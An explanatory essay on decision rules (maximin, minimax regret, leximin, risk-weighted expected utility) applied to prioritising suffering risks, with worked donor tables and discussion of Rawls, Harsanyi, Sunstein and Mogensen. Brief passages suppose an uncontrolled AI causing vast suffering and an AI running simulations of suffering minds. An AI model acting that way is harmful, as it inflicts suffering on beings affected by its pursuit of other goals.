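# Maximin and expected value as reasons to prioritise the worst futures

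## Suffering risks, uncertainty and a worked decision

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The term comes from researchers who want to improve the very long-term future and worry that it could contain enormous numbers of beings with miserable lives. Some of them think preventing such futures should take priority over other work on the long term, including preventing human extinction. Human extinction might leave an empty universe without suffering, but it might also leave behind an uncontrolled AI system that causes suffering on a vast scale.

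Two kinds of reasoning can support putting the worst futures first. The first considers only how bad the futures are. Its best-known form is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The second uses expected value, multiplying each future's badness by its probability, so the worst futures come first only if they still make up most of the total. The two are easy to confuse because both can favour the same project. But if the probability of the worst future drops from one in ten to one in a trillion, that future counts for far less under expected value and for just as much under maximin.

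Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), drew this distinction in a talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The published version, the Center's *S-risks* (2017), sets out an argument that he regards as flawed, though he doesn't claim anyone has made it: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He says s-risks are by definition the worst in scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad they are for each one). But that leaves out how probable they are, how easy they are to prevent and how many people already work on them. If their probability were zero, trying to reduce them would make no sense.

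The zero case does not quite separate the two kinds of reasoning, though, because a follower of maximin also ignores futures that cannot happen. A better test is a probability that is tiny but not zero. Daniel also sets aside a reading of the first premise as a value judgment that there is a special reason to avert the worst outcomes, whatever one expects to happen. He doubts that this judgment could support the argument on its own, but he does not say why.

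### What counts as a suffering risk

Two definitions of s-risks are in use. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives the absolute one, which defines s-risks as events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has occurred on Earth so far. Daniel's talk uses nearly the same wording but specifies *severe* suffering. In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), Baumann excludes animal farming as it exists today, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

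In *Review of the book*, a review of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, the philosopher Mat Rozas (2023) raises two objections to this definition. First, it is hard to say how bad a future must be to qualify, and he would rather count any scenario that may bring about substantial suffering. Second, he imagines a universe full of wonderful lives, each containing a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. With enough people, the total is astronomical, so the definition would count this happy universe as a very serious s-risk. The second objection works against a definition based on total suffering, but Daniel's word "severe" blocks it. The first is fair, but a blurred threshold matters little when comparing decision rules, because the cases disputed in that comparison lie far above it.

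A note at the head of Daniel's published talk defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that only "action-relevant" suffering counts, meaning suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over.

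This definition doesn't make clear whether to compare expected future suffering with the amount of suffering an event would cause or with the event's contribution to that expectation. Suppose the rest of the future contains 200 units of suffering in expectation, and some event would add a million units but has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The event easily qualifies on the first reading, because a million far exceeds 200, but falls far short on the second, because it adds only a thousandth of a unit to the expectation. The first reading also has the odd consequence that an almost certain catastrophe would hardly stand out, because it would already make up most of the expectation it is compared with. The second reading seems closer to what the Center means, since its guide links these "cosmically significant amounts" to the claim that a small set of factors accounts for large fractions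 of expected suffering.

On the second reading, probability is part of what makes something an s-risk, so anyone who adopts the definition has already partly accepted expected-value reasoning. The absolute definition, with "severe" kept in, leaves open whether to use maximin or expected-value reasoning, which makes it better for comparing the two.

Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by how they would come about:

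- An agential s-risk involves someone who wants to cause harm, such as a sadistic dictator with technology that multiplies the damage one person can do.
- An incidental s-risk is a by-product of some other goal. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of simulations to predict how others will behave, and the simulated minds might be capable of suffering.
- A natural s-risk needs no powerful agent at all. It would be one if the suffering of wild animals were common on many planets.

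The same suffering can fall under different headings depending on its cause. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental rather than natural. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others, partly because there is no sign that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe. Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the problem. This matters for probability because a catastrophe can happen in more ways if it doesn't require evil intent.

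### Known probabilities, deep uncertainty and unawareness

A decision under uncertainty has three parts, which H. Orri Stefánsson calls options, states and outcomes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Options are what a person can choose. States are the facts that determine what each option leads to, and the person doesn't fully know them. Outcomes are the results. For someone deciding whether to drive or take the train to work, the states include the traffic and how well the trains are running, and the outcomes include arriving on time and arriving late.

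Economists reserve the word "risk" for cases where the probabilities of the states are known, or known well enough to act on. A ball on a European roulette wheel, for example, has a 1/37 chance of landing on number 5. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients can reasonably act as if her own chance were 99%. In "suffering risk", the word instead means an unwanted event which may or may not occur, the first sense listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The name therefore does not imply that anyone knows the probability.

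With known probabilities, the orthodox advice is to go by expected value. If an option leads to amounts of suffering x₁, x₂, x₃ with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, its expected suffering is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃

and the best option is the one with the lowest total. One chance in a thousand of a million units counts for exactly as much as a certain thousand. For a single risk the calculation comes down to scope times probability, which Baumann (2017), in an introduction to s-risks, calls a good measure of how serious a risk is. Economists usually work with expected utility, which is the same kind of sum with a measure of how desirable each outcome is in place of the raw amounts.

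Expected utility theory assumes the axiom of continuity, which matters a good deal for the worst futures. As Stefánsson sets it out, however bad an outcome is, one should accept some risk of it if the chance of something better is high enough. Many people think they reject this, because they say no probability would make them accept a gamble between losing their life and winning £10. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, accepting a very small chance that a car will kill them. Someone who always gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome has to refuse the gamble at any odds, and has to explain how crossing the street differs from it.

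The probabilities needed to calculate expected value are often unknown. Stefánsson gives the example of a bet on a football match. The bettor can list the possible results, but they depend on factors such as whether a hot-headed midfielder gets sent off. Even if the midfielder has been sent off in 10% of his games so far, that does not settle how likely it is today. Stefánsson calls this "uncertainty", but "deep uncertainty" is a clearer name for cases where one can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them well-grounded probabilities.

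Deep uncertainty does not by itself rule out expected value. Economists usually have the decision-maker use her own subjective probabilities, and writers on s-risks do something similar. Daniel argues that people can use their best scientific theories and a lot of implicit knowledge about the world to form a probability distribution over how the future may go. He accepts that the remaining uncertainty will be high, but thinks such reasoning could still show that the chance of an s-risk is not negligible. Baumann points out that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be appreciable even if each scenario is very unlikely. He also cites factory farming as a smaller precedent. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability at no lower than 0.001 in his later book.

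These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they do not establish how probable it is. The football bettor can use the midfielder's record, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that spread through space from which to count how many ended in vast suffering. One disagreement between people who use probabilities and people who would rather do without them is therefore whether a figure such as 0.001 should go into a calculation at all.

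Unawareness is a deeper kind of ignorance, in which the list of states, outcomes or options is incomplete. Stefánsson's example is solar geo-engineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which could plausibly have consequences that nobody has considered. The long-term future is a more extreme case. Baumann compares people today with medieval scholars trying to anticipate the atomic bomb, and acknowledges that all his examples together may account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

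Baumann and Anthony DiGiovanni draw different but compatible conclusions from unawareness. Baumann thinks the overall probability of s-risks is not negligible, partly because they could arise in ways nobody has foreseen. DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that unawareness makes the standard expected-value framework ill-suited to impartial altruism, because people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter and their intuitive comparisons of strategies cannot account for the missing ones precisely enough. Something terrible could be quite likely to happen in a way nobody has imagined, and for that reason it could be hard to tell which projects make it less likely.

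### Three options and three futures

An invented decision shows how the rules differ. A donor can fund a broad programme, fund a targeted one, or do nothing. The future will turn out ordinary, bad or worst. The entries are units of suffering, so lower is better.

| Option | Ordinary future (probability 0.9 − p) | Bad future (probability 0.1) | Worst future (probability p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
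| Broad programme | 80 | 800 | 1,000,000 |
| Targeted programme | 100 | 1,000 | 900,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. The broad programme removes a fifth of the suffering in the ordinary and bad futures, or 20 and 200 units respectively, and none in the worst. The targeted programme removes a tenth of the suffering in the worst future, or 100,000 units, and none in the others.

The labels come from a distinction in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide. Targeted work starts from a model of one specific path to an s-risk and tries to block it, while broad work tries to improve things that matter on many paths, such as the stability of political institutions. According to the guide, broad work should help against s-risks too. In the invented example, it has no effect in the worst future, so that the donor has to choose between helping there and helping in the other futures.

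The table also simplifies by measuring all suffering on a single scale and adding it up, which is incompatible with some views of value. Another simplification is that both programmes change how much suffering each future contains, but not how likely each future is. Much actual work on s-risks aims to make the worst futures less likely, for instance by trying to keep malevolent people out of power. Someone calculating expected suffering would value cutting the probability of the worst future by a tenth almost as much as cutting its suffering by a tenth, while a follower of maximin would value only the cut in suffering.

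With no action, expected suffering is

100 × (0.9 − p) + 1,000 × 0.1 + 1,000,000 × p = 190 + 999,900p

If p is 0.001, the total is about 1,190 units, and the worst future contributes 1,000 of them. If p is one in a million, the total is about 191, and the worst future contributes one. The table is the same in both cases, but only the first has tail dominance, meaning that the worst few per cent of possible futures account for most expected suffering.

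If the donor knows p, she can do this sum for each row. Under deep uncertainty, she has the nine amounts but no value for p, and perhaps no good reason to trust the 0.1 either. She can supply her own probabilities or use a rule that needs none, such as maximin or minimax regret. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one in each state and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under unawareness, the table lacks a fourth column for a future that nobody has thought of, perhaps one in which the targeted programme backfires and makes things far worse. No rule applied to the three existing columns will take that future into account, whether or not the rule uses probabilities.

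## Maximin and minimax regret: choosing without probabilities

A donor who cannot estimate p can still rank the three options. One way is to compare their worst outcomes, using the maximin rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The worst outcome in the table is 1,000,000 units of suffering for no action and for the broad programme, and 900,000 for the targeted one, so she funds the targeted programme whatever the value of p.

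Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares options by how far each falls short of the best one in each future. This shortfall is called regret. In the worst future, for example, the targeted programme leaves 900,000 units and the other two options leave 1,000,000, so those two each have a regret of 100,000.

| Option | Regret in the ordinary future | Regret in the bad future | Regret in the worst future | Largest regret |
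|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 | 200 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Broad programme | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Targeted programme | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The donor picks the option with the smallest figure in the last column. That is the targeted programme again, at every p above zero.

Both rules rank no action and the broad programme equal, which is hard to accept because the broad programme leaves less suffering in the ordinary and bad futures and no more in the worst one. Leximin, a variant of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, and so on until two outcomes differ. The targeted programme still comes first. No action and the broad programme tie at 1,000,000, but their next-worst outcomes are 1,000 and 800, so the broad programme comes second.

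### Small improvements to the worst future

Maximin and minimax regret agree here only because the targeted programme does so much good in the worst future. Suppose it reduced the suffering there from 1,000,000 units to 999,900 instead of 900,000. A follower of maximin would still fund it because it makes the worst future less bad, and she would do so even if it reduced the suffering by a single unit.

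Under minimax regret she switches to the broad programme, because its largest regret is now 100, in the worst future, while the targeted programme's is 200, in the bad future. The two programmes would tie if the targeted one removed exactly 200 units from the worst future. So minimax regret takes account of how much each programme achieves, which maximin does not, and is the more sensible rule in this case. But the threshold of 200 units is the same whether the probability of the worst future is one in ten or one in a trillion.

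Minimax regret also behaves oddly, in that adding an option the donor would never choose can change which one she chooses. Suppose the targeted programme is still weakened, and she can also fund a crash programme that leaves 100 units in the ordinary future, 2,000 in the bad one and 999,000 in the worst. Its largest regret is 1,200, so she won't fund it. But its result in the worst future is the best yet, which raises the broad programme's largest regret to 1,000 and the targeted programme's to 900. She now prefers the targeted programme to the broad one, though neither has changed.

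### A milder worst future or a less likely one

Maximin is poor at evaluating work that makes the worst futures less probable. Suppose the worst future could come about through either a sadistic dictator or vast numbers of suffering simulated minds. A prevention programme would stop the dictator, and an ordinary future would follow instead. The programme would do nothing about the simulations, and it would add 1 unit of suffering to every future.

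| Option | Ordinary future | Bad future | Worst future through a dictator | Worst future through simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Prevention | 101 | 1,001 | 101 | 1,000,001 |

A follower of maximin rejects the programme, because its worst outcome is 1,000,001 units and the worst outcome of doing nothing is 1,000,000. She rejects it even if the dictator accounts for 99% of the danger. If prevention were free, she would be indifferent between it and doing nothing. Under leximin she would choose the free programme, but she would still reject one that cost 1 unit.

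Under minimax regret she accepts the programme easily. If she funds it, her largest regret is the 1 unit it costs. If she does nothing and the dictator appears, her regret is 1,000,000 minus 101, or 999,899.

Followed strictly, classic maximin therefore gives a reason to make the worst future less terrible or to close off every route to it, but no reason to make it merely less probable, for example by closing off one route out of two. This is a problem for using maximin to support targeted work on s-risks.

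### When prevention could backfire

Minimax regret can stop favouring prevention if prevention might itself cause the worst future. This happens if we add a state in which doing nothing would leave an ordinary future with 100 units, while the prevention programme would bring about the worst one, with 1,000,000 units including the programme's own cost. Perhaps a new dictator takes over the tools built to stop the old one. The largest regret from prevention is then 999,900, while the largest regret from doing nothing is still 999,899.

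The donor now does nothing, by a margin of one unit, which is the programme's cost in the future where it works. If the programme had saved a unit there instead, she would have funded it. Such a small sum decides the matter because the two disasters cancel out almost exactly, and minimax regret takes no account of the fact that one may be far more likely than the other.

Someone using expected value to reduce suffering would choose prevention if its chance of averting the worst future exceeds its chance of causing it by more than about one in a million. A donor who thinks prevention is ten times as likely to work as to backfire would therefore choose it, unless both chances are minute. But the calculation gives no answer either if the donor has no idea which is more likely, which is close to the position DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruists are in.

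The philosopher Neil Manson used the possibility that precautions backfire to criticise the precautionary principle, the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify protective measures before there is proof. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he considered a version that he called the catastrophe principle, on which any possibility of a catastrophe, however small, justifies preventing it. Manson compared this with Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of so great a reward outweighs what one gives up by believing. A familiar reply is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who fit their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to escape future harm. In the same way, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself, so the catastrophe principle supports both taking the precaution and not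 taking it.

This is one reason critics have called such principles paralysing, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) lists a related criticism of the strong form of the principle, that it tells people to care about only one kind of worst case and ignores the risk of harm that every policy carries. The objection works against any rule that treats the mere possibility of catastrophe as enough to justify precaution. Someone can escape it by saying that one catastrophe is more likely than the other, but then she is using probabilities.

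### Rawls's conditions and the precautionary principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and he used maximin to argue that they would arrange its inequalities to benefit the worst-off. But he did not recommend maximin for every decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him calling it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which have three features:

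- The person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- She cares very little about anything she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she would be rejecting have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The rule is attractive when all of these conditions hold. Without probabilities, the chooser can't work out an expected value. If the guaranteed minimum is good enough, she cares little about what more she could win, and gambling could leave her with something intolerable. Sunstein compares the gamble to a bet that one can lose but cannot really win.

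The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Where all three are met, he argued, people should take precautions against the worst case. In one of his examples, you choose between an option that will get you either $100 or a bullet and one that will get you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, the extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk. Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions. The climate's complexity makes the size and timing of the harm uncertain, the harm may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable.

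*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about the central environmental examples, and offers a handful of practices from navigation as a better match.

The first condition is the easiest to defend for suffering risks, because there is no track record from which to estimate their probabilities. But Sunstein distinguishes between having no idea of a probability and knowing that it lies within some range, which he calls bounded uncertainty. If Baumann is right that the probability of a suffering risk is at least 0.001, people are not wholly ignorant of it. A follower of maximin would have to say that this figure is too poorly grounded to use.

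The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Rawls had in mind a minimum that a person could accept. In the donor's table, maximin guarantees only that there will be no more than 900,000 units of suffering. She could hardly accept that outcome, and she has every reason to care about doing better. Most projects that might reduce s-risks are like this, because they make the worst futures somewhat milder or less likely without ruling them out. Rawls's argument would fit a project that removed the danger altogether and required little sacrifice, but if the sacrifice were that small, hardly anyone would need maximin to justify it.

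Sunstein makes the same complaint about maximin in general. He accepts that people might as well pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, but he doubts that real policy disputes are like that, because precautions usually have serious costs and risks of their own. A country that applied maximin to climate change would spend enormous sums at once, and he expects this would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. To use maximin for decisions like these, its defenders have to drop the condition about gains, and then they need a new argument.

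Gardiner also requires that the threat be realistic. Some such requirement is hard to avoid, because one can always imagine something worse. If the donor adds a column for a future with 10,000,000 units of suffering that neither programme can affect, all three options have the same worst case. Maximin then gives her no reason to prefer any of them, so she needs grounds for leaving that column out. Under leximin or minimax regret, she would still choose the targeted programme. The added column doesn't change the minimax regret result because no option carries any regret in a future that is the same whatever she does.

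But as Sunstein points out, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can assign at least some probabilities. He takes Gardiner to mean that people sometimes know a danger is trivially unlikely even when they know little else about its probability. This seems reasonable, but it changes the rule. Probability now determines which futures count, but has no further role. If a future only just passes this test, the donor gives its severity absolute priority, though she would have ignored it completely had it seemed slightly less credible.

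### Sunstein on costs, benefits and artificial intelligence

Sunstein himself thinks maximin can be reasonable under deep uncertainty (which he calls Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight), depending on what is at stake. He suggests asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and how much people would give up by following maximin. People can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities.

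In one of Sunstein's examples, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first. Sunstein finds maximin attractive if the step from −5 to −6 is a matter of life and death, but he sees little reason to follow it if that step hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. His approach resembles minimax regret in comparing the sizes of gains and losses. Minimax regret favours the second option if both good outcomes belong to one state and both bad ones to another, since the largest regret is then 5 for the first option and 1 for the second. But Sunstein leaves the weighing to judgment, so he doesn't have to accept a one-unit margin as decisive.

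He also describes a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser dangers with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. Removing any one of them is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything on a single possible catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent extremely bad things that are almost sure to happen. A donor with a limited budget who followed strict maximin would face the same problem, and the objection is at least as strong for s-risks as for ordinary regulation.

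Sunstein uses AI as one of his examples throughout, noting that some people think it creates a risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, to which nobody can assign a probability. He has some sympathy with them, suggesting that there is no good basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition about gains fails. He thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against possible catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds that regulators should pay attention to the best cases as well as the worst, so he supports precaution without giving the worst case absolute priority.

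### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational as a general rule, and also in Rawls's special circumstances. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York and getting two job offers on the same day. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. A follower of maximin has to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants to go. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

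Harsanyi thinks maximin's underlying fault is that it violates continuity, the axiom Stefánsson illustrated with the £10 note across the road. He thinks it is irrational to let a possible misfortune determine what you do no matter how unlikely you think it is.

One reply is that the example does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because people know roughly how often planes crash and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. Sunstein makes a similar point about the common complaint that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. The complaint makes sense when someone knows the odds and ignores them, but not under deep uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. He accepts that it could still apply under bounded uncertainty, for example if people knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%. So Harsanyi's example is decisive against maximin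 as a rule for all decisions, but not against using it only when probabilities are unavailable.

Harsanyi doubted that people ever choose without probabilities. Suppose someone offers you one of two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. You would be foolish to refuse both. If you bet on a win, you treat its probability as at least one half, and if you bet on a loss, as at most one half. More generally, he argued, anyone whose choices satisfy a few compelling requirements, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities.

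Sunstein agrees that choices can reveal probabilities of this kind but denies that this makes uncertainty disappear. One could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but no one would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that no one would act on it. The same seems true of the election bets. A person who has no idea who will win may pick either bet and would have been just as content with the other, so her choice gives no reason to trust the probability inferred from it.

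Even so, Harsanyi has a reply that doesn't depend on reliable probabilities. He argues that someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one or nearly one, and is responsible for that assumption even if she never states it. Acting as if an s-risk were nearly certain is surely more presumptuous than assigning it a probability of 0.001.

This description of maximin is not quite accurate. Suppose there are three options and two states. The first option leads to 6 units of suffering in both states, the second to 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, and the third to 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. A follower of maximin picks the first option. But whatever probabilities she gave the two states, one of the other options would have an expected suffering of 5 units or less. No probability would make her choice minimise expected suffering, so she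 is not acting on an extreme one. This answers the charge that she secretly assumes the worst, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who wanted her choice to make sense in terms of probability. The charge is closer to the truth in the donor's original table, because a donor who was nearly sure of the worst future would also fund the targeted programme.

Rawls replied to Harsanyi in a 1974 paper that maximin was for large-scale questions about the structure of a society, not for small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. A defender of maximin for s-risks might welcome this, since no question is larger in scale. But Harsanyi gave a strong response when he asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change, and why they should change there. His examples are also easy to enlarge, from one doctor with two patients to the health policy of a whole country.

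Harsanyi did think that maximin gives sensible advice, but only when it leads to the same choice as expected utility, or to one almost as good. In the donor's table, this happens if the worst future is fairly probable, because the targeted programme then also does the most to reduce expected suffering. But expected value already supports the programme in that case, so maximin adds nothing to the argument. Maximin makes a difference only when the worst future is so improbable that expected value favours something else, which is when Harsanyi's objection is most persuasive.

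### Giving priority to the worst outcome without ignoring probability

Some problems with classic maximin arise because it ignores every outcome except the worst. A rule can take account of the other outcomes and still give the worst one priority. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, compares three rules that put the worst outcome first.

His test is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose the prevention programme were free and could not backfire. It would dominate doing nothing, because it would make the worst future less likely and the ordinary one more likely, and change nothing else. It is hard to see any objection to such a programme, yet a follower of classic maximin is indifferent to it because the worst outcome is the same either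 way. Easwaran concludes that classic maximin violates stochastic dominance, and he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that respecting it may be the only requirement all reasonable decision theories share.

Leximin satisfies it. Once probabilities are available, a follower of leximin prefers the option with the lower chance of the worst outcome, and considers better outcomes only if those chances are equal. She would therefore accept any amount of extra suffering in ordinary futures, as long as they stayed less bad than the worst one, to reduce the chance of the worst from 0.001 to 0.000999. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises this problem for precautionary rules that make no allowance for acceptable risk. Under such a rule, even a tiny increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. The article argues that the two obvious ways of allowing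 for acceptable risk each violate a condition that a good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet.

Easwaran's own proposal extends Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which weights an option's outcomes by both probability and rank. With the outcomes ordered from best to worst, w is the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one. A function R turns w into a running total of weight, and each outcome's weight is the amount by which R rises when that outcome is added. If R(w) = w, the weights are just the probabilities, and the rule is ordinary expected value. In classic maximin, R stays at 0 until w reaches 1 and then jumps to 1, so the worst outcome has all the weight.

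Buchak requires R to stay between 0 and 1. Easwaran lets it rise without limit as w approaches 1. One of his examples is

R(w) = −log(1 − w)

With this function, the worst outcome has infinite weight and every other outcome has a finite weight greater than zero. If two options have different worst outcomes, that difference settles the choice. If their worst outcomes are the same, one can leave those out and compare the rest. Since every outcome has some weight, an improvement anywhere makes an option better, and the rule satisfies stochastic dominance. Easwaran also shows that it satisfies more of Buchak's axioms than leximin or classic maximin. Leximin does not fit this scheme, because it would need infinitely more weight at the bottom of the scale than just above it, infinitely more there than just above that, and so on.

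The infinite-weight rule gives a definite value to making the same worst case less probable. Suppose that there are only two possible futures, the worst one with probability p and an ordinary one, and call the difference in suffering between them g. Measured from the worst future, an option is worth

g × log(1/p)

Halving p therefore adds about 0.69g, whatever the value of p. Suppose the worst future contains 1,000,000 units of suffering and the ordinary one contains 100. To cut the chance of the worst future from one in a million to one in two million, a follower of this rule would accept up to about 48,000 extra units in the ordinary future, while someone minimising expected suffering would accept up to about half a unit.

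The exact exchange rate depends on the function R, and putting the worst outcome first does not determine which function to use. Easwaran's other main example with this property is tan(πw/2), under which the option is worth about g × 2/(πp) when p is small. Halving p then doubles the value, and the acceptable sacrifice rises to about 500,000 units. He compares the two functions using a pair of gambles. One gives 2 or 0 with equal chances. The other gives 2, x or 0, with a chance of a third each, so it is less likely to end in the worst outcome. Someone using expected value is indifferent between them when x is 1. With the logarithm she is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and with the tangent when it is about 0.73, so the tangent makes her more willing to give up value for a lower chance of the worst outcome.

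Easwaran's improved rule answers the complaint that maximin gives no credit for making a catastrophe less likely. But the worst outcome still has infinite weight, so the prevention programme that costs 1 unit in every future fails again, because a loss of 1,000,001 is worse than a loss of 1,000,000. A donor could fund it only if the cost fell outside the worst future, and she would also need to know p. Easwaran notes that classic maximin makes most sense for someone who has no view about probabilities and wants to compare options by a single feature. Such a person couldn't use his improved rule.

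## The worst-off, the worst suffering and the worst possible future

Maximin gives priority to the worst possible future. Someone who wants to prevent s-risks might instead give priority to whoever is worst off, or to the most intense suffering. Because all three views prioritise the "worst" of something, an argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

Priority to the worst-off is a view about who should benefit when not everyone can. Its best-known form is Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off members of society. For example, surgeons may earn more than cleaners if the higher pay draws enough people into surgery to leave the poorest better off than under equal pay. The principle applies even when everyone knows exactly what each arrangement would lead to. Rawls used the maximin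 choice rule to argue for it but avoided calling the principle itself "maximin", because that name usually meant a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

Priority to the most intense suffering is a view about value. On a lexical view, no amount of a lesser bad is worse than some amount of extreme suffering, so no number of mild headaches is worse than, say, a day of torture. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letters of words matter only if the first letters are the same.

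### Holding one priority without the others

Suppose a doctor can treat only one of two patients. Ann has a long life of poverty and constant dull aches. Ben has a happy life apart from one hour of agony, which the doctor could prevent. Ann's life as a whole is worse, so a doctor who gives priority to the worst-off treats her. A doctor with a lexical view about suffering treats Ben, as long as his agony counts as extreme and Ann's aches never do. The doctor knows what each treatment will achieve, so neither choice depends on a rule for making decisions under uncertainty.

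Suppose a government judges every outcome by the income of its poorest citizen. One policy guarantees that citizen 5 units, while another has a 99% chance of giving her 10 and a 1% chance of giving her nothing. Under maximin, the government chooses the guaranteed 5. If it maximises expected value, it chooses the gamble, which is worth 9.9 units on average. The government prioritises the worst-off citizen in both cases, but it prioritises the worst possible future only under maximin.

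It is also possible to follow maximin without caring especially about the worst-off or about intense suffering. Someone might measure how bad a future is by adding up all the suffering in it, and then face this choice:

| Option | Future with a torturer | Future with an epidemic of headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | One person tortured (10,000 units) | 900,000 mild headaches (900,000 units) |
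| Policy B | Nobody tortured (0 units) | 1,000,000 mild headaches (1,000,000 units) |

She chooses policy A because its worst possible total of suffering is lower. She accepts that someone may be tortured in one future to spare people headaches in the other, whereas a lexical view recommends the opposite.

Strict priority to the worst-off fits s-risks badly, because s-risks are defined by their scale. If one person will live in the worst possible agony whatever happens, a trillion more people in the same agony would not make the worst-off person any worse off. The lexical version of the principle, which Mendola's *Intuitive Maximin* (2005) describes, breaks ties between people as leximin breaks ties between possible outcomes, so the trillion others do count. But it still ranks a slight improvement for the worst-off person above rescuing a trillion people whose lives are only slightly better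 than hers. A lexical view about suffering can instead add up the extreme suffering, so that scale matters even when there is no tie to break.

### Mogensen's argument for a lexical view

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a careful statement of one such view, which he calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, some lives are so full of suffering that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, does not endorse the view, but he shows that it follows from five premises that many people would accept:

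- Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness).
- If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z (transitivity).
- People who exist either way, and whom the choice doesn't affect, make no difference to which population is better (separability).
- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives, meaning lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
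- Enough bad lives always outweigh any number of good lives added alongside them, even if the bad lives are only lousy.

To prove this, suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of lousy lives. By separability, we can add a second tortured life to both sides, so two tortured lives are no worse than one tortured life plus k lousy ones. Replacing the remaining tortured life with another k lousy lives shows that two tortured lives are no worse than 2k lousy ones. Repeating this shows that any number n of tortured lives is no worse than nk lousy ones. This contradicts the fourth premise, which says that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. So even a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

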